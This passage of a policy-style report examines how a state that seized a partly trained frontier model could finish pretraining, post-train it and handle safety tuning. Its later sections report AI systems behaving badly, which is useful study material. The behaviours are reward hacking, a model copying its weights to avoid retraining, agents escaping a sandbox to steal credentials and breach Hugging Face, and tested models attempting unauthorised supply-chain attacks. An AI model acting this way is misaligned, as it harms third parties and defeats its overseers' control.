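The 23 days for stopping early depend on the assumption that a tenth of the computation already spent is enough. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives some support for that figure. Its experiments follow Hägele and colleagues in lowering the learning rate over roughly the last 10% of training steps. They also resemble the state's situation, because they imitate runs of different lengths by annealing checkpoints from the middle of one run.

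Other developers use much longer or much shorter decays. The table shows several, with the time a decay of the same proportion would take in the hypothetical example at 30% utilisation.

| Model | Tokens before the decay | Tokens during the decay | Decay as a share of what came before | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-lite (experiment) | 7 trillion | 0.1 trillion | 1.4% | 3 days |
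| LLM-jp-4 8B, first phase | 6.1 trillion | 0.21 trillion | 3.4% | 8 days |
| Marin 32B | 5.4 trillion | 1.07 trillion | 20% | 46 days |
| Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | 20 trillion | 5 trillion | 25% | 59 days |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 15 trillion | 5 trillion | 33% | 78 days |

The Ling-lite experiment, from *WSM* (2025), is the weakest support for a very short decay. It compared decay curves over a fixed 100 billion tokens, so it doesn't rule out that a longer decay would have been better. The best curve was 1 − √x, where x is the completed fraction of the decay. It lowers the learning rate steeply at first, to half the peak after a quarter of the decay, and then more and more gently. Liu and colleagues and Nvidia use the same shape.

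In the Japanese project's trials of up to 500,000 steps, about 2 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues found that longer decays generally gave better results over the range tested. The length mattered much more than whether the rate ended at exactly zero. *IMU-1* (2026), a study of small models, reports a less regular pattern. A decay over 20% of the run matched the cosine schedule, at a loss of 3.125. A decay over 30% ended at 3.172, and a decay over 10% ended at 3.234, which was worse than no decay at all (3.188). Nearly all other evidence shows that decay lowers the loss, so the 10% result may be partly due to chance or other settings, but it is still a reason to distrust a precise figure for the decay length.

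During the longest decays in the table, the models kept learning while their parameters settled. Nvidia switched Nemotron 3 Ultra to higher-quality data at about the point where the decay began, and the model learned from it throughout the last 5 trillion tokens. A state that only wanted the parameters to settle could use fewer tokens. The state in the example should therefore expect a useful annealed model after one to eight weeks at 30% utilisation, and about three weeks is a reasonable central guess. It would benefit from using its best mathematics, code and science text for this stage.

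The state can also choose a point in between. With 90 days, for example, it could continue the main run for about 60 and anneal for the last 30, ending at 83% of the planned computation. For an internal tool, the shortest route looks more sensible, especially because later training can replace some of the missing pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A state that wants to match the finished system has much more reason to complete the run.

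### When training becomes unstable

The formula assumes that pretraining proceeds steadily, but large runs often break down. The first sign is usually a spike, a sudden jump in the loss. The model may recover within a few updates, or the run may diverge, meaning that the loss keeps rising and the model gets worse. Engineers also watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the change that the training algorithm computes for the parameters, because it often rises sharply when a run diverges.

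Nvidia published a detailed account of two divergences in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a model with 550 billion parameters. The engineers found the cause of the first, which came at around 8 trillion tokens. To speed up communication between chips, they had started adding up some of the computed changes with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The 16-bit format keeps so few digits that adding 0.2 to 100 gives 100, so the slight contributions from two small parts of the model, which predict tokens further ahead, vanished from the sums. The loss of one of these parts began to spike before the main loss did. Training became stable after the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit format.

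Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Its engineers tried a more precise number format throughout the model, but the loss diverged in the same way. They then returned to the checkpoint at about 15 trillion tokens and started lowering the learning rate immediately, which prevented the divergence. They tested lowering it over 5 and 10 trillion tokens, chose the shorter option and cut the total run to 20 trillion. This is the closest public example of what the host state would do if it stopped early. Nvidia reports that the resulting base model was significantly more accurate than other public base models, so stopping early did not ruin it. Lowering the learning rate may be the easiest way for a state to deal with an instability it doesn't understand.

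The rollback from about 16 to about 15 trillion tokens also discarded training equal to roughly 5% of the final run's length. In the hypothetical example, losing 5% of the planned computation would delay the state's site by about 20 days.

Rolling back also requires earlier checkpoints, because the latest one may already contain the beginnings of a failure. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the signals passing through the early layers began to grow at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at about 11 trillion, long before the second divergence, though Nvidia could not show that these changes caused it. A state that seized a training run would have good reason to take every saved checkpoint and all the training logs.

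### Trinity's failed first runs

Mixture-of-experts models can also fail because of how they distribute tokens. Many of their layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to a few of them. Trinity Large has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses four per token. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the others stop learning, and the model loses part of its capacity.

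Engineers measure the imbalance with MaxVio, which is the load on the busiest expert minus the average load, divided by the average load. Zero means perfect balance, and 3 means the busiest expert handles four times the average. In the first runs of Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues found that the loss fell normally and the experts were roughly balanced early on. MaxVio stayed stable for a while, then suddenly climbed as experts collapsed, and both the loss and the test scores stopped improving.

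The team first tried three individual remedies. They lowered the learning rate, changed how the training treated the parameters that keep signals at a constant scale, and made the scaling less sensitive to very small numbers. Each helped for a time, and then the same failure returned. With little time left, they made six changes at once:

- They replaced the method that keeps experts balanced. The usual method moves an expert's score up or down by a fixed amount, so it can never settle exactly. The new one makes small corrections for small imbalances and smooths them over time.
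- They returned from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the main calculations.
- They added a small penalty to stop the model's raw output scores from growing without limit.
- They added another small penalty for uneven use of experts within a single sequence of text.
- They raised the number of ordinary layers at the start of the model, which have no experts, from three to six.
- They stopped tokens from drawing on text in a different document that happened to be in the same training sequence.

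After this, the experts stayed balanced and the loss fell smoothly. A programming error had switched off the penalty on output scores, so only five of the six changes were active when training became stable. The team introduced the penalty mid-run but had to reduce it to a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values destabilised the model. They had no time to test the changes separately, so nobody knows which were necessary.

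The host state would inherit a configuration like this one, with the fixes in place, but would have little idea which of them it could safely change. It could adjust the balancing method, the penalties and the number format mid-run, but it could not undo some other decisions. Adding ordinary layers, for example, would change the model itself and require new training for those layers. If the partners' design proved unstable late in the run, the state would have to stop early or find a milder remedy.

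Most of the difficult work would be over, however, if the seizure came after the partners had stabilised the run. Arcee AI describes the main Trinity run as smooth from then on, with no loss spikes over its 33 days. But the slides for a 2026 talk by the engineer Matej Sirovatka, *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, list random expert collapse and random spikes in the gradient norm among the problems, and give the solution as "one golden goose run". A state's prospects would depend heavily on whether it seized such a run or a troubled earlier one, and test scores alone might not show which it had.

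### Faulty hardware and a smaller cluster

The formula also assumes that the chips keep working. Sirovatka and colleagues trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips and had intermittent chip faults, which firmware updates gradually reduced. They kept spare machines ready, worked on restarting quickly, and set up an alarm that went off if three minutes passed without a completed training step.

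Software also caused trouble. Early test versions of PyTorch, the program library underneath the training code, did not fully support the new chips, and later versions ran more slowly. The engineers tested versions until they found a good one. According to Sirovatka, one upgrade cut throughput by 10%. In the hypothetical example, that slowdown would add about 17 days to the 156.

A host that seized its site in the middle of a run would have machines that had already run the job, but it might not have the people who knew the machines' faults. The chip maker could also withhold repairs, spare parts and software updates. The number of working chips would then fall over the months needed to finish the run, which is another reason to do a short anneal first.

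Finally, the partners will have divided the work among more chips than the state holds. Engineers combine several ways of dividing a large model's training. Groups of chips can process different text, share the arithmetic of one layer, hold different experts, or hold different layers. The best combination depends on the number of chips and the links between them. Liu and colleagues handled changing numbers of machines by measuring the speed of each feasible combination and using the fastest. The model, the learning rate and the amount of text per update stayed the same, so the change affected only where the calculations took place. A host with a leading laboratory adjusts the layout routinely, but a small laboratory would have to learn how, and a poor layout would lower utilisation.

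A site with a fifth of the chips takes five times as long over each update if it keeps the partners' batch size, the amount of text that goes into one update. The state might recover a little of the lost speed by using smaller batches. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that reducing the batch from 1,024 sequences to 512, and then to 256, improved the model for the same amount of text. They settled on 512 because the smallest batches used their chips inefficiently. Changing the batch size in the middle of a run would probably require a new learning rate, with some risk of instability.

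All of this evidence comes from much smaller runs than the hypothetical one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. By that estimate, Trinity Large used about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and Nemotron 3 Ultra about 6.6 × 10^24, so the hypothetical run is roughly 750 times larger than the first and 150 times larger than the second. Frontier developers rarely publish how often their runs fail.

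## From base model to assistant and agent: the post-training gap

After the anneal, the state has a settled base model that still only continues text. To make it follow requests, reason through problems and work with software, developers train it on worked examples, then on problems whose answers a program can check, then on longer tasks that require tools. They often repeat parts of this sequence. With light post-training, Trinity Large scored 63.3% on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning model that Arcee AI later built on the same base scored 76.3%.

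Besides computing power, the state needs good examples, reliable graders, realistic practice tasks and people who can tell when training is going wrong.

### Fine-tuning on worked examples

Each example in supervised fine-tuning contains a request and a good response, with markers that show where each begins. Engineers usually compute the loss only on the response tokens (loss masking), so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. The learning rate is much lower than in pretraining, because large updates could overwrite what the model already knows. Sirovatka and colleagues raised the rate to a tenth of its pretraining peak and then lowered it steadily to zero.

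Arcee took its examples from public collections and its own work. It combined human-written prompts with material generated by stronger models, then filtered the result for quality, format and length. Much of the programming data consisted of recordings of an agent doing multi-step tasks in OpenCode, a free program that lets a model edit files and run commands. The recordings include the edits, commands and test results, so they show the model the whole cycle of changing a program, testing it and correcting it, while ordinary examples show only the finished code.

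In an interview with Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast on AI, Arcee's Lucas Atkins said the collection had 230 billion tokens. The company's largest earlier set had about 5 billion. The new collection is still equal to only 1.4% of Trinity Large's pretraining text. At the pace of the pretraining run, one pass through it would take about 11 hours on the same 2,048 chips, and probably somewhat longer because the team used sequences eight times as long.

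Most of the effort therefore goes into the collection. A host with a small laboratory could generate much of it with freely downloadable models, without access to the partners' systems. It would still need people to write prompts for the work it cares about, and programmers to record agents doing that work.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems lowered its scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average. The mathematics results alone would not have revealed this. The loss is avoidable, at least with a broad mixture of examples. Trinity Large scored 82.6% on MMLU as a base model and 87.2% after its light post-training, although the two scores come from separate test suites.

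Mixture-of-experts models can also be difficult to move to a new setup for post-training. Arcee moved its two smaller Trinity models to a separate cluster of 64 chips for post-training, and Atkins recalled many problems. For Trinity Large, the team added fine-tuning to the pretraining software and ran it on the original cluster. A state that seized the partners' training software along with the checkpoint could do the same. Without that software, it would have to make the model work in another program before fine-tuning it.

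### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A common version of reinforcement learning for mathematics works like this:

1. The software gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write several attempts, each a full line of reasoning. The attempts differ because the software chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
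3. The training algorithm makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.
4. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

The algorithm needs a standard for "better". Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

a = (r − m) / s

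Here r is the reward for one attempt, m is the average reward of the group and s is its standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The value of a sets how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages that attempt. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so a is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

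A weak checkpoint may solve a problem only once in 50 attempts, which gives it a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 48% chance in 32. The state's engineers would therefore want problems that the model can already solve occasionally. Making many more attempts per problem is a poor substitute. Bansal and colleagues compared five attempts with 64 on easy and hard sets of problems and found similar final accuracy, but training with five attempts reached it with much less computing, especially on the hard set.

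The main inputs are problems and graders. Bansal and colleagues took about 80,000 school-level problems from a public collection. Mathematics and programming are well suited because a program can check an answer or run a test. Intelligence analysis and policy advice rarely have an answer key. For requests without one, Sirovatka and colleagues used a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how good a response is. A state would have to train one on the judgements of its own experts or use another model as the judge, and the trained model would inherit the judge's mistakes.

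Reinforcement learning also needs two programs running together, one that generates attempts on some chips and one that updates the parameters on others. With a mixture-of-experts model, the two programs can send the same token to different experts, as Arcee's pretraining lead, Varun Singh, explained in the Interconnects interview. The second program then works with probabilities that differ from the ones that produced the attempt, which makes training less stable. Arcee used public software for both jobs, which the state could download, but the state would need engineers who can find such mismatches.

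The best-known failure is reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write programs that detect the tests and print the expected results. Bansal and colleagues saw a mild form of this. They gave a partial reward of 0.1 for correct formatting, and one run on a very early checkpoint reached a reward of only 10% on held-out problems, all of it from formatting. The failure was visible only on the held-out problems, because the reward on the training problems looked almost the same as in a successful run.

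The model's answers can also lose variety. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose while pass@32 fell slightly. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but no longer found some of its rarer solutions. Doing both kinds of training at once and averaging the updates gave the best pass@32 among recipes with one example solution per problem, but a lower pass@1.

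In the same experiments, reinforcement learning preserved general knowledge much better than fine-tuning did. It barely changed scores on the benchmarks outside mathematics. A state worried about damaging the seized model might therefore keep fine-tuning light and rely more on reinforcement learning.

### Training in environments with tools

An agent has to take actions as well as answer questions. To train one, developers build environments, each with a starting situation, a set of tools and a way to check the outcome. In a programming environment, the starting situation might be a folder of code with a bug in it. The model issues a command, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses the next command. At the end, a test suite checks whether the bug is gone. The model may get only one reward for dozens of commands, which gives the training algorithm little information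 about which ones helped.

Building environments takes labour because each one needs working software, a supply of tasks and a grader that is hard to cheat. Atkins described the field's next stage as scaling up, with developers going from about ten environments to a hundred. In January 2026 he called Arcee's own reinforcement learning rather immature. He said the model could not yet do research that takes a hundred tool calls, and called this the company's "next major hurdle".

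Long tasks exposed weaknesses in the preview that Arcee released that month. In a customer case study, NVIDIA lists gaps in using tools over many turns, keeping track of context and following instructions. It also reports that the preview processed 3.37 trillion tokens for users in its first two months, and such wide use shows a developer where a model fails. A state running a seized model in secret would have to find such faults with only its own staff.

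Arcee then trained the model on tool-calling records, multi-step tasks and long chains of reasoning. Its model card compares the result with four other models of early 2026, which are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three Chinese open models:

| Test | What it measures | Trinity-Large-Thinking | The four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Airline | Customer service for an airline, with tools | 88.0 | 80.0 to 82.0 |
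| Tau2-Telecom | Customer service for a phone company, with tools | 94.7 | 84.8 to 98.2 |
| PinchBench | Everyday tasks for a personal agent | 91.9 | 84.8 to 93.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 63.2 | 70.8 to 75.6 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 52.3 | 53.1 to 75.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 76.3 | 81.6 to 89.2 |

These are the company's own figures. They suggest that a small team can match much larger developers on some agent tasks within months, while software repair and science remain harder. A state that wanted an internal tool for its programmers would care most about software repair, where Trinity trailed all four.

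A trained agent can still fail because of the software around it. Trinity-Large-Thinking writes out its reasoning before each answer, and that reasoning has to stay in the conversation history. If the operator removes it, the model can lose track of its reasoning and issue malformed commands, according to Arcee's model card. Engineers who didn't know this might blame the training and spend weeks on unnecessary repairs to the model.

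### Repeated rounds: DeepSeek-R1 and Composer

Developers often repeat these steps, because an improved model can write better examples for the next round. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this pattern widely known. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, with no worked examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages.

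For R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable reasoning examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It had the improved model write a large number of answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning also covered helpfulness and refusals. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on 512 chips took about 198 hours for the experimental model and 80 hours for R1, less than 12 days in total. These figures leave out failed experiments and data preparation.

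The method reduces the state's dependence on outside teachers. After one successful round, the seized model could write much of its own fine-tuning material.

Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, is the strongest public example of an outsider training a model that someone else pretrained. Its Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued pretraining and then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A Cursor employee said at the release that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

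Cursor's share of the computing includes both continued pretraining and post-training, so the remark doesn't establish that post-training used more computing than pretraining, though people often read it that way. It does show that a company with a large amount of computing and good tasks can improve a base model it did not build. Cursor had both, and its programming product supplied realistic work. Cursor also started from a finished model, so its success doesn't show whether an interrupted run can be repaired.

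The state could not copy Cursor's proportions on a frontier-sized model and would have to rely on a smaller, more selective post-training programme. In the hypothetical example, the seized checkpoint already contains 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Post-training with three times that much compute would take the state's single site almost two years at 30% utilisation, and much longer at the lower utilisation normal in reinforcement learning.

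### How long Trinity took

Trinity Large has the clearest public timeline. Arcee AI has about 30 employees, and The Decoder reports that pretraining took 33 days and cost about half of the venture capital the company had raised. Plushcap's *Arcee AI Blog*, an index of the company's posts, dates the Trinity Large announcement to 27 January 2026 and the reasoning model's to 1 April, 64 days later. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* describes the January release as lightly post-trained and still undergoing reinforcement learning.

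Much of the apparent gain on AIME 2025 in those 64 days, from 24.4% to 96.3%, already existed in January. Just before the preview came out, Atkins told Interconnects that a reasoning version still in training was scoring in the mid-eighties. The preview was a different kind of model that answered without a long chain of reasoning.

| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
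| Finished base model | Not reported | 43.9 | 66.0 |
| Preview, 27 January | 24.4 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Unreleased reasoning version, January | Mid-eighties | 75 | 82 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking, 1 April | 96.3 | 76.3 | 83.4 |

From January to April, the reasoning version gained about ten points on AIME and only one or two on the other tests. The AIME 2025 questions had also been public for almost a year, so some may have been in the training data. Most of the benefit of those two months was probably in tool use and long tasks, which these tests don't measure. A state that wanted a model to answer difficult technical questions could therefore have one well before it had a dependable agent.

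Arcee's staff had advantages that a host with a small laboratory would lack. Thirteen people worked on the model every day, and the company had made its money since 2023 by post-training other developers' models. Two partner companies supplied data and computing. A team with that experience could plausibly turn a good base model into a capable agent in two to four months. A less experienced team might need much longer, mainly because it would have to build environments and learn to recognise the failures described above.

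The amount of computing that post-training needs is less certain. Sirovatka and colleagues wrote that the short reinforcement learning stage for the preview ran on the same 2,048-chip cluster as pretraining. Atkins said that reinforcement learning used about half of the cluster, and he expected another month of training after the preview. A month on 1,024 chips is about 45% of pretraining's chip time. In the hypothetical example, the same proportion would occupy the state's site for about 177 days. Nobody knows whether the proportion holds for much larger models, and the state could stop sooner. But it would be wrong to assume that post-training a frontier model takes only a few days of computing.

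The base model also affects how well post-training works. Atkins observed that recent developers use roughly the last 30% of pretraining to prepare a model for reinforcement learning by adding data that resembles post-training material. He found these models much easier to improve than older ones. A mid-run checkpoint would lack most of this preparation, so a state that stopped pretraining early could add similar data during the anneal.

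### What post-training can do for an under-trained model

Two studies from 2026 tested the state's problem directly by starting reinforcement learning from checkpoints at different stages of pretraining, but their models were far smaller than a frontier system.

Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model of 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained each checkpoint on school mathematics in several ways, including reinforcement learning alone and reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. At 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed, and some runs failed to improve. By 10 billion tokens, a fifth of the way through pretraining, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

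Results were worse on MATH, a harder set of problems, where reinforcement learning alone trailed the usual sequence throughout pretraining. A model with four times as many parameters scored higher but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining data helped far more, and brought reinforcement learning alone level with fine-tuning.

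This supports annealing the seized model on the best mathematics, code and science text available, though less strongly than it seems to, because Bansal and colleagues spread their extra text over the whole run, while the state could add it only at the end.

A seized frontier checkpoint would probably be well past the stage at which reinforcement learning fails. The threshold of 10 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters is ten tokens per parameter, and Trinity Large had seen about 25 per parameter at its 10-trillion-token checkpoint. The comparison is rough, since nobody has shown that the threshold rises in proportion to parameter count. A more practical test, from Bansal and colleagues, is to measure the base model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Checkpoints that solved more problems in many attempts before reinforcement learning also solved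 more after it.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the benefit of better pretraining remains after post-training. They used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle. The experiments covered 36 combinations of four model sizes and several amounts of pretraining.

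Over the range they tested, the score R rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing spent on reinforcement learning, C:

R = R₀ + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

- R₀ is the score at a reference amount of computing, C₀.
- B is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing.

Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher R₀, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score almost perfectly at the largest amounts of compute. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also tended to have a larger B. An under-trained model therefore starts lower and gains less from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, so under this formula extra reinforcement learning does not close the gap. The gap can close on easy tasks, where the stronger model has little room left to improve. This helps someone who wants an internal tool for routine work more than a state that wants to match the developers'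 finished system.

The 20-million-parameter model performed best when reinforcement learning used 5% of a small computing budget or 32% of a large one. Once pretraining had gone far enough, additional computing helped more in reinforcement learning. A state that seized a run 90% of the way through would therefore have good reason to move quickly to post-training, while one that seized it at 30% would gain more from continuing pretraining first.

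Shen and colleagues checked the result outside chess with a language model of about 1 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and annealed each on 5 billion more before post-training, much as the state would do with a copy of its checkpoint. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. They warn that the formula describes only the range they measured. Trinity Large has about 400 times as many parameters as their largest model and was pretrained on 85 times as many tokens as their longest mathematics run.

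### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The value of a seized checkpoint also depends on whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to a base model or only draw out those it already has, which has been disputed since 2025. If it can add abilities, the state can make up for missing pretraining with more reinforcement learning. If not, the unfinished model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and the state has to continue pretraining to raise that limit.

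Shen and colleagues summarise the opposing views on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. They found that, with enough attempts per problem, the base model solved at least as many problems as the trained one. Yuan and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

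The two studies of early checkpoints suggest that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ran the training. Bansal and colleagues reproduced Yue and colleagues' finding when they fine-tuned a model before reinforcement learning. When they skipped fine-tuning, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose substantially, so the model was solving problems it had rarely or never solved before. They suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning only refined them. They tested only small models on mathematics.

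Shen and colleagues always fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, and pass@16 stayed nearly flat in their larger models, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But Shen's team could also see the probability that the model gave to every legal move, and uniformly sharpening the model's existing preferences explained only 17% of the change after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move.

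On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move was the model's top choice, but a different wrong move also had a large share. Since training can strengthen errors as well as correct answers, a rising average score doesn't guarantee that the model is improving on the hardest tasks.

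These results don't settle whether a move with almost no probability counts as an ability the model already had. The answer matters less to a state with modest aims. Training that raises a model's rate of finding a correct program from one in 30 attempts to nine in ten turns a model of little use to a programmer into a very useful one, even if it adds no new ability. Where a program can check the answer, the state could even use the weaker model by running it many times and keeping an attempt that passes. The limit set by the base model matters more to a state that wants to match finished frontier systems, and in both studies better-pretrained checkpoints still did better after reinforcement learning.

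## Safety tuning: what a state would need and what it could skip

A state might expect to skip safety tuning more than any other part of post-training, since companies do it partly to protect the public from their customers and the state might want the model only for its own staff. The state could drop some of this training and lose little. Other parts keep the model under the control of whoever runs it, and a state that skipped those would mostly endanger itself.

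### Why a base model neither refuses nor obeys

Arcee AI lists its Trinity Large checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens as having no alignment, instruction formatting or preference training, and warns of "raw or unstable behaviors". A state that seized such a checkpoint would have no trained refusals to remove, but the model would not have been trained to obey instructions either.

The model continues the text it is given as it would any document, and the person typing has no special authority over it. If an analyst types "Summarise the attached report by noon", the model may produce a summary, but it may also produce a colleague's reply asking for more time, or further instructions to other people in the office. A dangerous request might likewise be followed by an answer, a rebuke from another forum user, or even a refusal, since the web now contains many conversations in which a chatbot declines.

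The checkpoint may already include some safety work, depending on what the partners put in their training text. OpenAI attributes part of the improved behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to the composition of its pretraining data, and has said it is adding more pretraining text on unauthorised access and destructive actions. If the partners did the same, the state would get a little of this work with the checkpoint, unless they kept that text for the end of the run.

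### Four kinds of training under one name

People use "safety tuning" for at least four kinds of training, and a state would not treat them alike.

| Kind of training | Internal tool for the state's staff | Service for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Could skip most of it | Would replace it with its own rules |
| Following instructions reliably | Needs it | Needs it |
| Staying within authorised scope | Could skip it if the model only writes text; needs it for agents | Needs it |
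| Expressing approved political content | Could mostly skip it | Would have to write its own version |

A company trains its model to refuse some requests in order to protect outsiders from its users. The users of a state's internal tool would be its own staff, working on tasks the state has chosen, and refusals would often get in their way. In the short post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects a state to want a model without guardrails for purposes such as mass surveillance and weapons development. The state would probably still want a few refusals, so that a disloyal employee could not use the model against it.

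The values that a developer trains into a finished model can also work against a state. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests where users were involved in serious wrongdoing and the model had been told to take initiative. In these tests the model frequently locked people out of computer systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. In another test it copied its weights to an outside organisation after finding evidence that it would be retrained for the Wagner group, a Russian military contractor. Anthropic saw such copying only in a few extreme scenarios. A seized base model would not have had the training that produces these values.

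Instruction following comes mostly from the general post-training that the state has to do anyway. The part that matters for safety is how the model handles conflicting instructions. A model receives standing instructions from its operator (the system prompt), requests from a user, and text from documents it reads. An adversary may have hidden commands in some of those documents, which is called prompt injection. An intelligence agency routinely reads hostile material, so a model that followed every instruction it came across would be a liability.

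A model stays within scope if it uses only the accounts, tools and machines that its user has authorised for the task. Refusal training does little to ensure this, because a model can go out of scope while doing an acceptable task. An agent that runs commands has many more ways to exceed its scope than a model that only writes text for a person to read.

A base model reproduces the mixture of opinions in its training text. To make it follow an official political line, a state would need its own examples and graders, because it could not borrow anyone else's. This would often make the model worse for internal analysts, who need an accurate picture of what foreigners and the state's own citizens think. But a country with strict censorship might require this tuning before a public chatbot could launch.

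### Capable agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to find and exploit a weakness in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents exploited flaws in an internal server for software packages, reached the internet, and found login credentials that other people had exposed. They used these to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their tasks.

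The incident was only partly a failure of finished, safety-trained models, though people often cite it as one. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It was comparable in scale to the company's released model GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role and ran with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore closer to the host state's situation than the usual description suggests, since the state would also have a capable model without the final work that goes into a product.

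OpenAI traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could not see. It found a flaw that let it reach and copy the original, and it received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, although the interface had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights on its machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype.

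This makes scope training hard to skip. A state that turns its base model into an agent through reinforcement learning will use imperfect tasks, and some will reward the model for bypassing a restriction. Impossible tasks seem especially risky. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. This risk matters because a state would want its agents to work on difficult problems.

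Agents also harmed OpenAI itself. They overloaded its package server until it went down on 4 July. On 19 July they took administrator control of part of its computing infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test.

Models that have been through a developer's full safety training can also take unauthorised actions. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that a target relies on) in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope,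 then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and Astra may have recognised that the tests were simulations.

The institute has also seen this outside simulations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its account of 122 attempts at two cyber challenges in July 2026. In 19 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on a code-sharing site and approached the maintainer of a real software project as part of an attack. The attempts failed, and it is unclear whether the model recognised that the people were real.

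Astra does better on ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, in which a monitor flagged 34 severe cases for Astra, about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the other results, which come from attack exercises without safeguards rather than routine programming. A state that seized a model for its cyber abilities would be working under conditions closer to those exercises.

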